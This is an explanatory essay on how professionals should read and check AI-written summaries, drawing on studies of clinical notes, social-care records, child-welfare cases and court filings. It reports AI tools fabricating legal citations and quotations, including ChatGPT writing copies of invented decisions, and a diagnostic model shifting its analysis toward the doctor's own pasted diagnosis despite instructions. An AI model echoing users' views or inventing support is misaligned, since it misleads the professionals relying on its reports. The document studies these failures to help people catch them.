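This is less alarming when compared with how doctors did. Seven physicians summarised the records of 13 of the patients and averaged 0.05. They are unlikely to have missed nearly everything important. They probably wrote a few lines on what they thought mattered, while the scoring rewarded a long list of findings. The results are therefore better evidence of how much any summary leaves out than of how much harm the gaps would do.

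The models did worse when they had to find the notes themselves. In a separate test on 100 patients, GPT 5.3 scored 0.34 when the researchers gave it the relevant parts of the chart. It scored 0.14, with failed attempts counted as zero, when it had only a patient identifier and had to search the record. The invented charts lacked the contradictions and documentation errors of real ones, so real charts may be harder still.

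AI summaries also still contain fabrications. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on rewriting radiology reports for patients. Two radiologists and GPT-5 checked a sample of 105 cases for fabrications. In 66 of them (63%), at least two of the three assessors flagged at least one.

A fabrication rate means little without its definition. The rate is 2% at Stanford and 63% here, but the tasks differ, and an explanation added to help a patient may count as a statement that the report does not support. The radiologists also often disagreed about what to flag.

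### When the facts are right and the emphasis is wrong

The clearest evidence on emphasis comes from social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions by social workers in a London borough of 617 older people's needs. Rickman used a language model to write a second version of each, changing only the person's gender, and discarded pairs whose sentence or word counts showed other changes. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

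The standard was counterfactual fairness, which means that changing only the person's gender should not change the output. In simplified form, for a record x and every possible summary y,

P(y | x, man) = P(y | x, woman).

Google's Gemma showed significant gender differences, while Meta's Llama 3, also from 2024, did not. Given the same records, Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. It also described men's limitations more directly.

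| Word in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | 373 | 276 |
| Complex | 167 | 105 |
| Disabled | 18 | 1 |
| Despite | 478 | 753 |

The summaries often used "despite" to say that a woman was managing well even with her impairments. In one pair, the man's summary said he went into hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary called the same three illnesses "subsequent health complications".

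Rickman checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men or leaving them out for women by searching every summary for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original. There were only 18 such cases across all four models, so the differences came mainly from omission.

Examples like the fall are the most striking ones, and the average differences were modest. Rickman did not test whether care managers would make different decisions, but they plausibly would, since they judge urgency partly from these descriptions. More troubling, no reader could have found the pattern from one file. "Health complications" looks suspicious only when compared with the summary for an otherwise identical man, which readers don't have in ordinary work.

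Models can also drop the words that show how sure the writer was. In the radiology study, the researchers substituted single terms in the reports and checked whether the summaries reflected the change. The two models missed a changed disease in 8% and 12% of cases. They missed changes involving the word "suspicious" in 52% and 59% of cases, although there were only 46 of these. Radiologists use that word to mark a finding that needs following up, and a patient who never sees it may not realise that follow-up is needed.

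AI summaries can also get the timing of events wrong. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the one-sentence summary that opens an emergency doctor's note. At first the model presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and assigned old test results to the current visit. Either mistake could mislead a doctor even though the condition or result was real. Adding three physician-written examples to the instructions reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

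Goodman, Yi and Morgan argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024 that there are many accurate ways to summarise the same record, and no single correct choice of what to include or in what order. They wrote that differences in length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024).

Their evidence was a small demonstration with ChatGPT-4, which EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes in more detail. Repeating the same prompt on the same discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and stressed different parts of the history. The summary of past admissions also differed depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia. When a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough,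 the model added "fever". Fever completes a typical set of pneumonia symptoms, so the addition might lead a doctor to a diagnosis that the report alone would not suggest.

Summaries are supposed to be selective, and a doctor worried about a heart attack wants the cardiac history first. Some of Golchini and colleagues' reviewers preferred the summary that gave them a better idea of what might be causing the patient's pain. But if a doctor's suspicion shapes the summary, the summary is not independent support for that suspicion, just as a sepsis score is not independent evidence of sepsis if it rises because the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Goodman and colleagues did not measure how often such shifts occur or whether they change treatment, and called for clinical studies to find out.

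They also pointed to a gap in American regulation. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, but a tool that produces general text without a specific prediction may not count as one. Goodman wanted the agency to clarify that some requests, such as asking for a patient's history relevant to heart failure risk, do turn a summary tool into a device.

### When professionals disagree about what is relevant

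In the studies of clinical notes, doctors could usually settle what a summary should have contained, but this can be much harder in child welfare. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system so long. Each family had a service plan listing activities, such as working with a mediator on custody. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to summarise each case note and then to assess, from its own summary, whether the family was making progress on an activity.

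One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and made the same judgement, consulting colleagues at the agency when unsure. The researchers measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.60 in cases of up to 145 days, 0.40 in cases of 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 in the longest cases. The main problem was false reports of progress. In the 233-to-387-day cases, the model reported progress in 47% of the notes that the human reader had judged irrelevant to the plan. It missed about 15% of the relevant notes.

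Some of the causes were technical. The model interpreted phrases such as "safety plan" in their everyday sense and did not recognise the abbreviated name of a local hospital. The researchers had removed people's names, so the model could not always identify which parent had done something. They had chosen a small model that could run on the agency's own computers to protect the families' privacy. A stronger model would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

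Other cases had no agreed answer. One plan required the agency to help two separated parents work with a mediator. The parents kept fighting, and the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them to schedule visits with the children. From a management perspective, this might not count as progress on the mediation activity, because mediation was not the caseworker's job. But it might count, because caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. A more capable model could give either answer, and the manager reading its summary would not know that the case could be read both ways.

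In the longest cases, new problems such as a parent's arrest or drug use also made the original plan out of date, and fewer of the later notes related to it. A summary organised around the old plan could describe every activity on it accurately and still miss the reason the case was open.

### People make these mistakes too

Human summaries are also incomplete and sometimes wrong. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. When they had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, the clinicians fabricated slightly more than the model but omitted less.

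Direct comparisons have had mixed results. The emergency department study favoured the model. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. Reviewers who did not know who had written each summary found the AI ones less complete but about equally correct, and trusted fewer of them. In a test on five standard cases, 11 AI note-taking tools scored below 18 human note takers, according to HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026).

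| Comparison | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco discharge summaries: errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Dutch discharge summaries: share that reviewers trusted | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Emergency one-line summaries: accuracy out of 5 | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Emergency one-line summaries: completeness out of 5 | 3.69 | 3.25 |

Golchini and colleagues say that their emergency result probably overstates the model's advantage. The doctors had written their sentences after meeting the patient, but the reviewers judged both versions against the older notes that the model had used, so something true that a doctor learned at the bedside could look invented. Reviewers preferred the model's sentence in 50 of 99 cases and the doctor's in 38, a gap that could be due to chance. In one case, both sentences reported a clot in a vein of the brain that the final scan did not appear to show.

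It would be unreasonable to reject AI summaries just because they contain errors. Care records can span decades, so the realistic alternative is often to skim them quickly. Rickman notes that people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know about important details in their records.

But there are still reasons to read an AI summary differently from a colleague's. The colleague has often met the person and can answer questions about what the summary left out. A single model may also give every file in an organisation the same slant, whereas colleagues' habits vary.

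Errors can remain in an AI summary after a person has edited it. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) discuss an experiment by Small and colleagues with a summary tool built into a hospital record system. Junior doctors had ten minutes to review each patient's record and three to edit the summary. The AI drafts were more complete than the human ones and needed less editing, but they contained more fabrications, some of which remained after editing. The doctors did not know the patients, and Subramanian and Rosner suggest that ten minutes may have been too short to catch subtle errors.

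### What to ask before relying on a summary

A reader should first find out which documents the model used. In the emergency department study, the model chose its own sources and used only about half of the available notes. Its one-line summary did not show which notes it had left out. A list of documents with their dates would at least show whether last week's scan was included.

It also helps to know what the model was asked to do. A summary written to investigate pneumonia, or to track progress against last year's service plan, may be a poor guide to anything else.

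The next step is to identify the facts the decision depends on and check whether the summary mentions each one. For a prescription, these include allergies, current medicines and kidney function. If the summary does not mention allergies, the patient may have none, the record may not cover them, or the model may have left them out. Asgari and colleagues sometimes instructed the model to write "unknown" or "not mentioned" when the transcript did not contain the information. A reader can act on those words, but could easily overlook the gap if the model left it blank.

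Small details are worth a second look, particularly dates, negatives and expressions of doubt. The reader should check when something happened, who said it, and whether the doctor diagnosed the condition or only suspected it. If a summary uses a vague phrase such as "health complications", the reader should ask which ones.

An organisation should be able to say whether anyone has tested its version of the tool, with the same instructions, on similar records. A low error rate on short consultations is weak evidence that the tool will summarise a ten-year case file accurately, and changing the instructions can raise the error rate.

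Finally, the reader can ask which statement in the summary would change the decision if it were false. That statement is worth looking up in the record even if the tool is usually right.

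## Choosing when to look: before or after forming a view

A reader who checks a doubtful statement against the record has usually read the summary already, and it may have shaped what they expect to find. Professionals can often choose whether to look at the tool's output first, form their own view first, or keep the output and the record side by side.

| Arrangement | What the professional does | Cost in time | Risk to attention |
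|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | Reads the output, then as much of the record as seems necessary | Usually the least | Looks mainly for what the output mentions |
| Own view first | Reads the record, notes a provisional decision, then opens the output and may revise | Usually the most | Defends the provisional decision and discounts the output |
| Side by side | Reads the record with the output next to it or marked on it | Depends on the form of the output | Switches between two texts, or reads only the marked passages |

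Whether professionals look at a risk score before or after forming a view makes little difference to how long a decision takes, because a score can be read in seconds. The order matters much more with a summary, because reading the full record first uses up most of the time the summary should save.

### Anchoring and the narrowing of search

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one meets, even after seeing good reasons to move away from it. Suppose two judges see the same file and the same "high risk" label, but one sees the label before the file and the other sees it afterwards. If both gave every piece of evidence its proper weight, the order would not matter. For a hypothesis H, a record R and a tool's output T,

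P(H | R, then T) = P(H | T, then R).

If the order changes the decision, at least one of the judges has weighed something badly, but the difference alone doesn't show which.

*Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and similar biases influenced their decisions. Later research found that irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, concludes that knowing about bias in the abstract is not enough to prevent it.

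Anchoring on a tool can also help. If the tool is more accurate than the reader, moving towards its answer will improve the reader's decisions on average, though it can still do harm when the tool is wrong.

A summary can also narrow what the reader looks for. If the summary of an asylum interview says the claim is about religion, a caseworker may read the transcript for religion and miss a political arrest. This can be worse than anchoring, which further reading may correct, because a caseworker who has stopped looking never sees the evidence that would change their mind.

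Suppose a doctor reading alone and the tool would each miss a critical fact in 10% of charts. If their misses are independent, both will miss it in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of charts. If the doctor reads only the parts of the chart that the summary mentions, the figure goes back up to 10%. This is the main argument for forming a view first, but the benefit disappears if the doctor then ignores what the tool found.

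### Diagnosis with the tool first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy American doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, using GPT-4 with special instructions. One group of 27 saw the tool's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then pasted the case and their answers into the tool, read its response and decided whether to revise.

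Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they saw its output after forming their own view and 85% when they saw it before. The three-point gap could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6 points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for a patient's care, the doctors who saw the tool first scored 8.9 points higher. That is some evidence for putting the tool first, but the model alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the measure, so any order that made doctors follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. The overall scores do not show which order is safer when the model is wrong. Trials with planted errors test that better.

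Forming a view first took slightly longer, an average of 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when doctors used the tool first, but the difference could be chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. The written cases were short, though, and reading a real chart first would take much longer.

The doctors' views also influenced the model, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently first. Everett and colleagues compared 29 of its analyses from each group, covering two of the cases. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of comparisons when it worked without the doctor's answers, and in 48% when the doctor had pasted them in.

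A doctor who enters their own diagnosis into an AI tool and gets the same one back has learned less from the agreement than it seems. To avoid this, the doctor can write the diagnosis down elsewhere and give the tool only the details of the case until it has answered.

### When the tool is wrong

An older experiment did separate cases where the tool was right from those where it was wrong. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The tool estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the flags along with the X-ray, and the other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the flags.

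Radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% in the other group. The gap was 11 points for non-critical findings but only two for critical ones. The radiologists may have taken more care over findings that threatened the animal's life.

Accuracy depended on whether the tool was right. These figures cover the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree.

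| | Flags from the start | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the tool was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the tool was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If the tool is right on a share p of findings, seeing the flags from the start changes accuracy by

2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4 percentage points.

This is positive when p is above two-thirds. The sample was too small for two-thirds to be a reliable threshold, and the formula counts every error as equally serious. But the formula shows why the better order depends partly on how good the tool is.

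Those who formed a view first rarely changed it. After seeing the tool's output, they revised only 70 of 10,560 findings. Those 70 were about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the tool. The tool was more accurate than they were on most measures, so they probably should have revised more, but they seem to have anchored on their first answers.

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study were more willing to revise. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's response, and fell in 8%. One possible reason is that the AI gave arguments and showed where its assessment differed from the doctor's, while the X-ray tool gave only a flag and a percentage.

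Forming a view first did not slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

### The Columbia study of physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 153 primary care physicians each diagnose 12 photographs of skin conditions. The AI's suggestion was right for about 79% of the photographs. Some physicians saw only the suggestion and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The researchers randomly assigned them to see this material before or after giving their own diagnosis.

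The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. Whether they consulted the AI before or after forming a view made no detectable difference to their final accuracy.

The order may have affected how much physicians deferred to the AI. The researchers called a physician deferential if they gave no correct answer on any photograph that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Xu, the lead author, described this as "particularly strong deference" in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

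The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the physicians, the gap was 12 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The abstract of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, reproduced in Stanford's *All Publications*, states more cautiously that seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

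The measure of deference is also crude. A physician typically saw two or three photographs that the AI got wrong, and the study counted a physician who got all of them wrong as deferential. If these photographs were as hard as the others, a physician who ignored the AI completely would still have about a 78% chance (0.885²) of being counted as deferential with two photographs, or 69% (0.885³) with three.

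Wrong suggestions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and they may be right, but accuracy was only about 11.5% to begin with, so it could not have fallen much. Medical students met the study's definition of deference more often than physicians did. This may be because experience protects people, but less skilled participants are also more likely to meet that definition without following the AI at all.

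Xu's explanation of the difference is still plausible. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports Xu's view that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while non-experts use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. If so, an experienced doctor who reads the explanation before thinking about the case loses some of the advantage of experience.

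### Help beside the document

Lawyers often need to find particular facts in a document, and for this task the form of the help may matter more than its timing. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 students from nine American law schools three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The students could see each complaint on screen while they answered factual questions, judged whether the plaintiff should win and explained why.

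Each student received a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. The highlighting was darkest on the words that most influenced the model's summary. Students without AI took an average of 22 minutes, and those with highlighting alone took just under 16, about 30% less. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone.

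Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The help had no detectable effect on students' views of the merits or on whether they read to the end. In a second paper on the same experiment, highlighting did not change the share of time they spent on each part of the document. Highlighting sped up their reading, with no sign that it narrowed their search.

Why highlighting helped is harder to explain than why the summary didn't, because students did no better on the questions whose answers were highlighted. One sentence saying that a company wrongly tried to collect a debt doesn't help anyone find the company's address for service. A longer summary with references to the relevant pages might have done better.

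The experiment tested only good summaries. The researchers used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had judged fit to publish, and 58 of the original 100 qualified. Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, supplied the model and employed two of the authors. The data were collected in 2022, and current models can produce much fuller summaries.

### Where a summary appears

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, directly tested the effect of when people see a summary, but with consumers, not professionals. In the study, 278 American adults rated four Amazon products on a five-point scale. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. Some summaries were favourable and some were not, so they sometimes contradicted the reviews.

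The researchers measured the influence of each source as

influence = (rating after − rating before) × direction,

where direction is +1 for a favourable source and −1 for an unfavourable one. Their estimates imply that a summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews were about equally influential in either position, and could change an opinion that the summary had formed.

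People also underestimated the summaries' influence. The summary moved a person's rating more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. Summaries therefore often influenced people who had ranked them as less helpful than the reviews. The ranking was relative, so these people did not necessarily think the summaries were useless.

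Choosing a dog leash for an imaginary friend is very different from deciding an asylum claim, and professionals have training and duties that shoppers lack. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious when a lawyer says a summary made no difference, because people may be sincere about this but wrong.

Relying on the file to correct a first impression would also be unwise. Everyone in the experiment saw the reviews, but a busy professional may not go on to read the file. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that people who saw an AI summary above their search results were less likely to click on the links.

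### The small choices inside a memo

A judge who starts with a summary may adopt many of the choices built into it without noticing. Dominguez Braswell calls these choices "micro-judgments", and they include which filing to read first, how to order the events, which facts deserve most attention and which precedent is closest. Although none of them is a ruling, each makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see.

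An AI tool can turn a case file into a chronology, a list of issues and an outline within seconds, but the judge sees only the result, not the choices that went into it. Dominguez Braswell considers these hidden choices far more dangerous than fabrications. A judge can look up a fake citation, but may never think of a different way to frame the issue.

One objection is that human clerks also frame the issues, build the chronology and select the authorities when they write a bench memo to prepare a judge for a case. Dominguez Braswell accepts this, and admits to being unable to reconstruct every small choice behind a past ruling.

 

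That reply is right that hidden choices are not new and are not in themselves a reason to prefer a clerk's memo, but a clerk's memo is easier to question. A judge can ask the clerk why a fact is missing, and over a year will learn where that clerk tends to go wrong. A model will also give a reason if asked, but it generates that reason in response to the question, and the reason may not be why the fact was left out.

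The same precaution works for both. A judge can frame the issue before opening any memo, then compare that framing with each party's. If it closely matches one side's brief, the judge may have anchored on that brief. Dominguez Braswell also suggests having the software record the judge's first leaning and show it again later, to test whether the analysis has merely confirmed it.

Dominguez Braswell already uses standing instructions to create such pauses, but finds they work inconsistently. Recording a first leaning could also make it harder to change, as seems to have happened with the veterinary radiologists. Courts would need to protect these records as they protect a judge's private notes.

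### Which order suits which decision

Professionals should usually form their own view before looking at the tool's output when missing a fact would do serious harm and they have to read the record anyway. For a judge deciding whether to detain someone, this takes little extra time and keeps the judge's reading independent of the tool. The judge should write down a provisional view and the main reason for it, then go back to the record if the tool's output differs.

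Starting with the tool makes more sense under severe time pressure, if local testing has shown it to be reliable. A doctor with five minutes and ten years of notes will probably learn more from a good summary than from whichever pages are on top. Some scores have to come first because they are meant to direct attention. A nurse can't form a separate view of forty patients before using an early warning score to decide whom to see.

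An experienced professional's first view is more worth having than a trainee's because it is more likely to expose a mistake by the tool. A trainee may gain more from a good suggestion, but is less able to recognise a bad one. Relying on the tool may also stop trainees from acquiring the skill, which gives supervisors a separate reason to ask for their view first.

Keeping the AI output beside the record makes sense when professionals are searching for known facts in a document they will read anyway. Highlighting is the best-supported form of help for this, though the evidence comes from law students working with good output.

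When a file is very long, the professional can compromise by reading only the one or two most important documents before opening the summary, such as the latest scan or the applicant's own statement. They can also write down the questions the decision depends on. This takes minutes rather than hours and makes it easier to notice when the summary leaves a question unanswered. None of these experiments tested this compromise, so the case for it rests on what they suggest about anchoring and search.

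## Checking the output against the record

Professionals who rely on an AI summary have to compare at least part of it with the record, whichever they read first. Checking every line would use up most of the time the summary saves, so they need to choose what to check first, what to compare it with and when to stop.

### What to check first, and against what

Some faults take much less effort to find than others. Checking that a court case exists takes seconds, while finding an omission can mean reading the whole record. The effort estimates in this table are rough guides.

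| Fault | What exposes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invented court case or test result | Looking it up | Seconds |
| Wrong name, date, dose or severity | Opening the original entry | About a minute |
| Real source that does not support the statement | Reading the relevant passage | Minutes |
| Event that happened after the tool wrote its draft | Reading the newest entries | Minutes |
| Missing fact that the reader had no reason to expect | Reading the record | As long as the record takes |

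It makes sense to start with the statements that would change the decision if they were false, checking the easiest ones first. In medical notes, these are often small details. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, clinicians frequently correct names, doses and test details. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, for which ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments, an AI summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". That error could lead a doctor towards the wrong treatment, and checking the original entry would have revealed it immediately. But the same physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than fabrications.

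The reader should compare the statement with the original entry, not with another summary, which may repeat the same mistake. Asking the AI tool to confirm its own answer isn't a check either. Judges in an English immigration case asked Google's AI about *Horleston*, a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. Each time they reworded the question, it named a different panel of judges, all of whom had plausibly been sitting in that court at the time.

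In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court rulings on such incidents.

### Three questions about a legal citation

The judges who asked about *Horleston* sit in the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals and challenges to Home Office decisions in the UK. They had seen a considerable rise in fictitious authorities (earlier decisions that a lawyer relies on) in the second half of 2025. In response, the tribunal changed the form that lawyers use to apply for judicial review, as the judges explain in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). A lawyer must now sign a statement that every authority cited

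- exists,
- "may be located using the citation provided", and
- "supports the proposition of law for which it is cited".

A lawyer who signs this and has cited a false authority should ordinarily expect the tribunal to refer them to their regulator.

The judgment concerned two sets of documents that lawyers had filed before the change. Four of the authorities cited in them show why the tribunal asks all three questions.

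| Authority | Does it exist? | Is it at the citation given? | Does it support the point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Horleston* | No | No, the citation leads to a case about equal pay | No |
| *OE (Nigeria)* | The judge could not find it | No, no case has that citation | No |
| *Muhandiramge* | A case of that name exists, from another court and year | No | No |
| *Dzineku-Liggison* | Yes | No | No |

A lawyer who searched only for the name *Dzineku-Liggison* would have found a real case and might have stopped there. Judge Blundell, who read the papers, had decided that case and knew it did not support the point in the lawyers' document.

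Software can help check whether a cited case exists, but it is much less help in checking whether the case supports the argument. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that matches a citation against more than 18 million in its database. The tool shows whether the case exists and where to read it. Someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. A lawyer also needs a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, to learn whether another court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client's position is likely to notice that an AI draft has conceded a point unnecessarily or dropped a strong argument.

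Looking up citations probably catches about half of the errors that courts have noticed. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by LawDistrict, a commercial firm, of 3,609 errors in American cases. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misrepresented cases may well be higher, since an opponent or judge can spot an invented case much more easily than a misrepresented one.

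### Why lawyers skip the check

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

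The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, but more than five weeks of the quarter remained and recent rulings may take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. If that is right, lawyers may have fewer invented cases to catch, and the fall is not evidence that they check more carefully.

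Charlotin also thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered". The database can't show how often lawyers skip the check, because it leaves out accurate filings and unnoticed fakes. But it is consistent with lawyers skipping the check because it usually finds nothing. If an AI tool invented one citation in 200, for example, a lawyer who checked 100 citations would have a 61% chance (0.995^100) of finding no fakes. After a few such filings, the check may feel like a waste of time, although a single fake can lead to a fine.

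Individual cases also point to misplaced trust. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over seven false or misrepresented quotations, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The chatbot Claude had written the first draft, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in it. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. The clerk's warning should have prompted a full check. Charlotin's data also suggest that time pressure makes the problem worse.

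Lawyers have some reason to trust a specialist product more than a public chatbot, but specialist products also make mistakes. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures predate the current models.

Others assume that a colleague has done the checking. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, a part-time trainee in one of the Upper Tribunal's two cases drafted the document without verifying the references, and the supervising solicitor signed the claim form. In 2026, a Mississippi judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a case and warned local lawyers against acting as a "rubberstamp" for work that others had prepared. Judges can make the same mistake, and some of their own orders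 have contained invented citations.

### What doctors miss when they edit

Doctors who edit AI drafts can improve the wording of a sentence without checking whether it is true. The NYU experiment with a summary tool inside the hospital's record system gives some evidence of this. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used 100 hospital stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Each stay had two summaries, one written by physicians at the time and one generated by software using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

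Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both accounts without knowing who had written them. They had ten minutes with the patient's record and three minutes for each edit. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. Two attendings assessed each pair, giving 200 comparisons.

The researchers measured editing as

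share edited = character changes / length of the longer version (original or edited).

Residents edited 31.5% of the AI accounts on average and 44.8% of the physicians' accounts. Small and colleagues took this as a sign that the AI drafts were better before editing. The attendings found them more complete, but also found more inaccuracies in the accounts that had started as AI drafts.

| Which edited account was freer of fabrications? | Comparisons |
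|---|---|
| The physician's | 52 (26%) |
| The AI's | 19 (9.5%) |
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |

When residents edit little of the AI's text, it may be correct, or it may read so well that they miss its errors. Small suspects automation bias, and warned in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that AI can convince clinicians that its output is right.

In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the physician's account, the attending rated it only slightly better. The attendings attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The models of the time could not process a whole chart at once, so the software had to summarise summaries, which often confused the dates. Newer models do not need this step, so the error rate is out of date. The study did not assess whether the errors could have harmed anyone. Its finding about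 editing is more likely to still hold, because newer drafts probably read even better.

An experiment on messages to patients measured more directly how many errors doctors catch. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the doctors left two-thirds of the faulty replies uncorrected. For each faulty reply, at least 13 doctors missed the problem, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

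The catch rate of one-third is a rough estimate because it is based on only four faulty replies, and doctors might take more care with patients they know. But in ordinary work they have little time to check. At NYU, AI drafts saved doctors about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Opening the chart to confirm one test result could easily take longer than that.

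Doctors can also avoid the risk by ignoring the draft, but unused drafts still create work. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more text to look through. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them, and that the time savings were inconsistent.

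### Do source links help with omissions?

After the NYU study, the hospital and Epic, the supplier of its record system, added links from each fact in an AI draft to the clinical note it came from. Subramanian and Rosner consider this a key feature because it lets a busy doctor find and verify a statement quickly. The doctor still has to open the note, though, and the note may be wrong or out of date. NYU planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on the quality of notes and the time doctors spend on them.

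Source links make fabrications easier to find. They are much less useful for finding omissions, because a fact left out of the summary has no link to follow.

The Stanford pilot, which ran from August to October 2025, is the closest thing to a test of source links. Its tool used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft each summary, refine it and check it for fabrications. It linked every statement to a source note, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The doctors who gave feedback never reported a wrong link, but a quarter of the summaries they assessed had omissions. The pilot had no comparison group without links, so it can't show whether links helped a little, but it does show that a summary can have accurate links throughout and still leave out something relevant.

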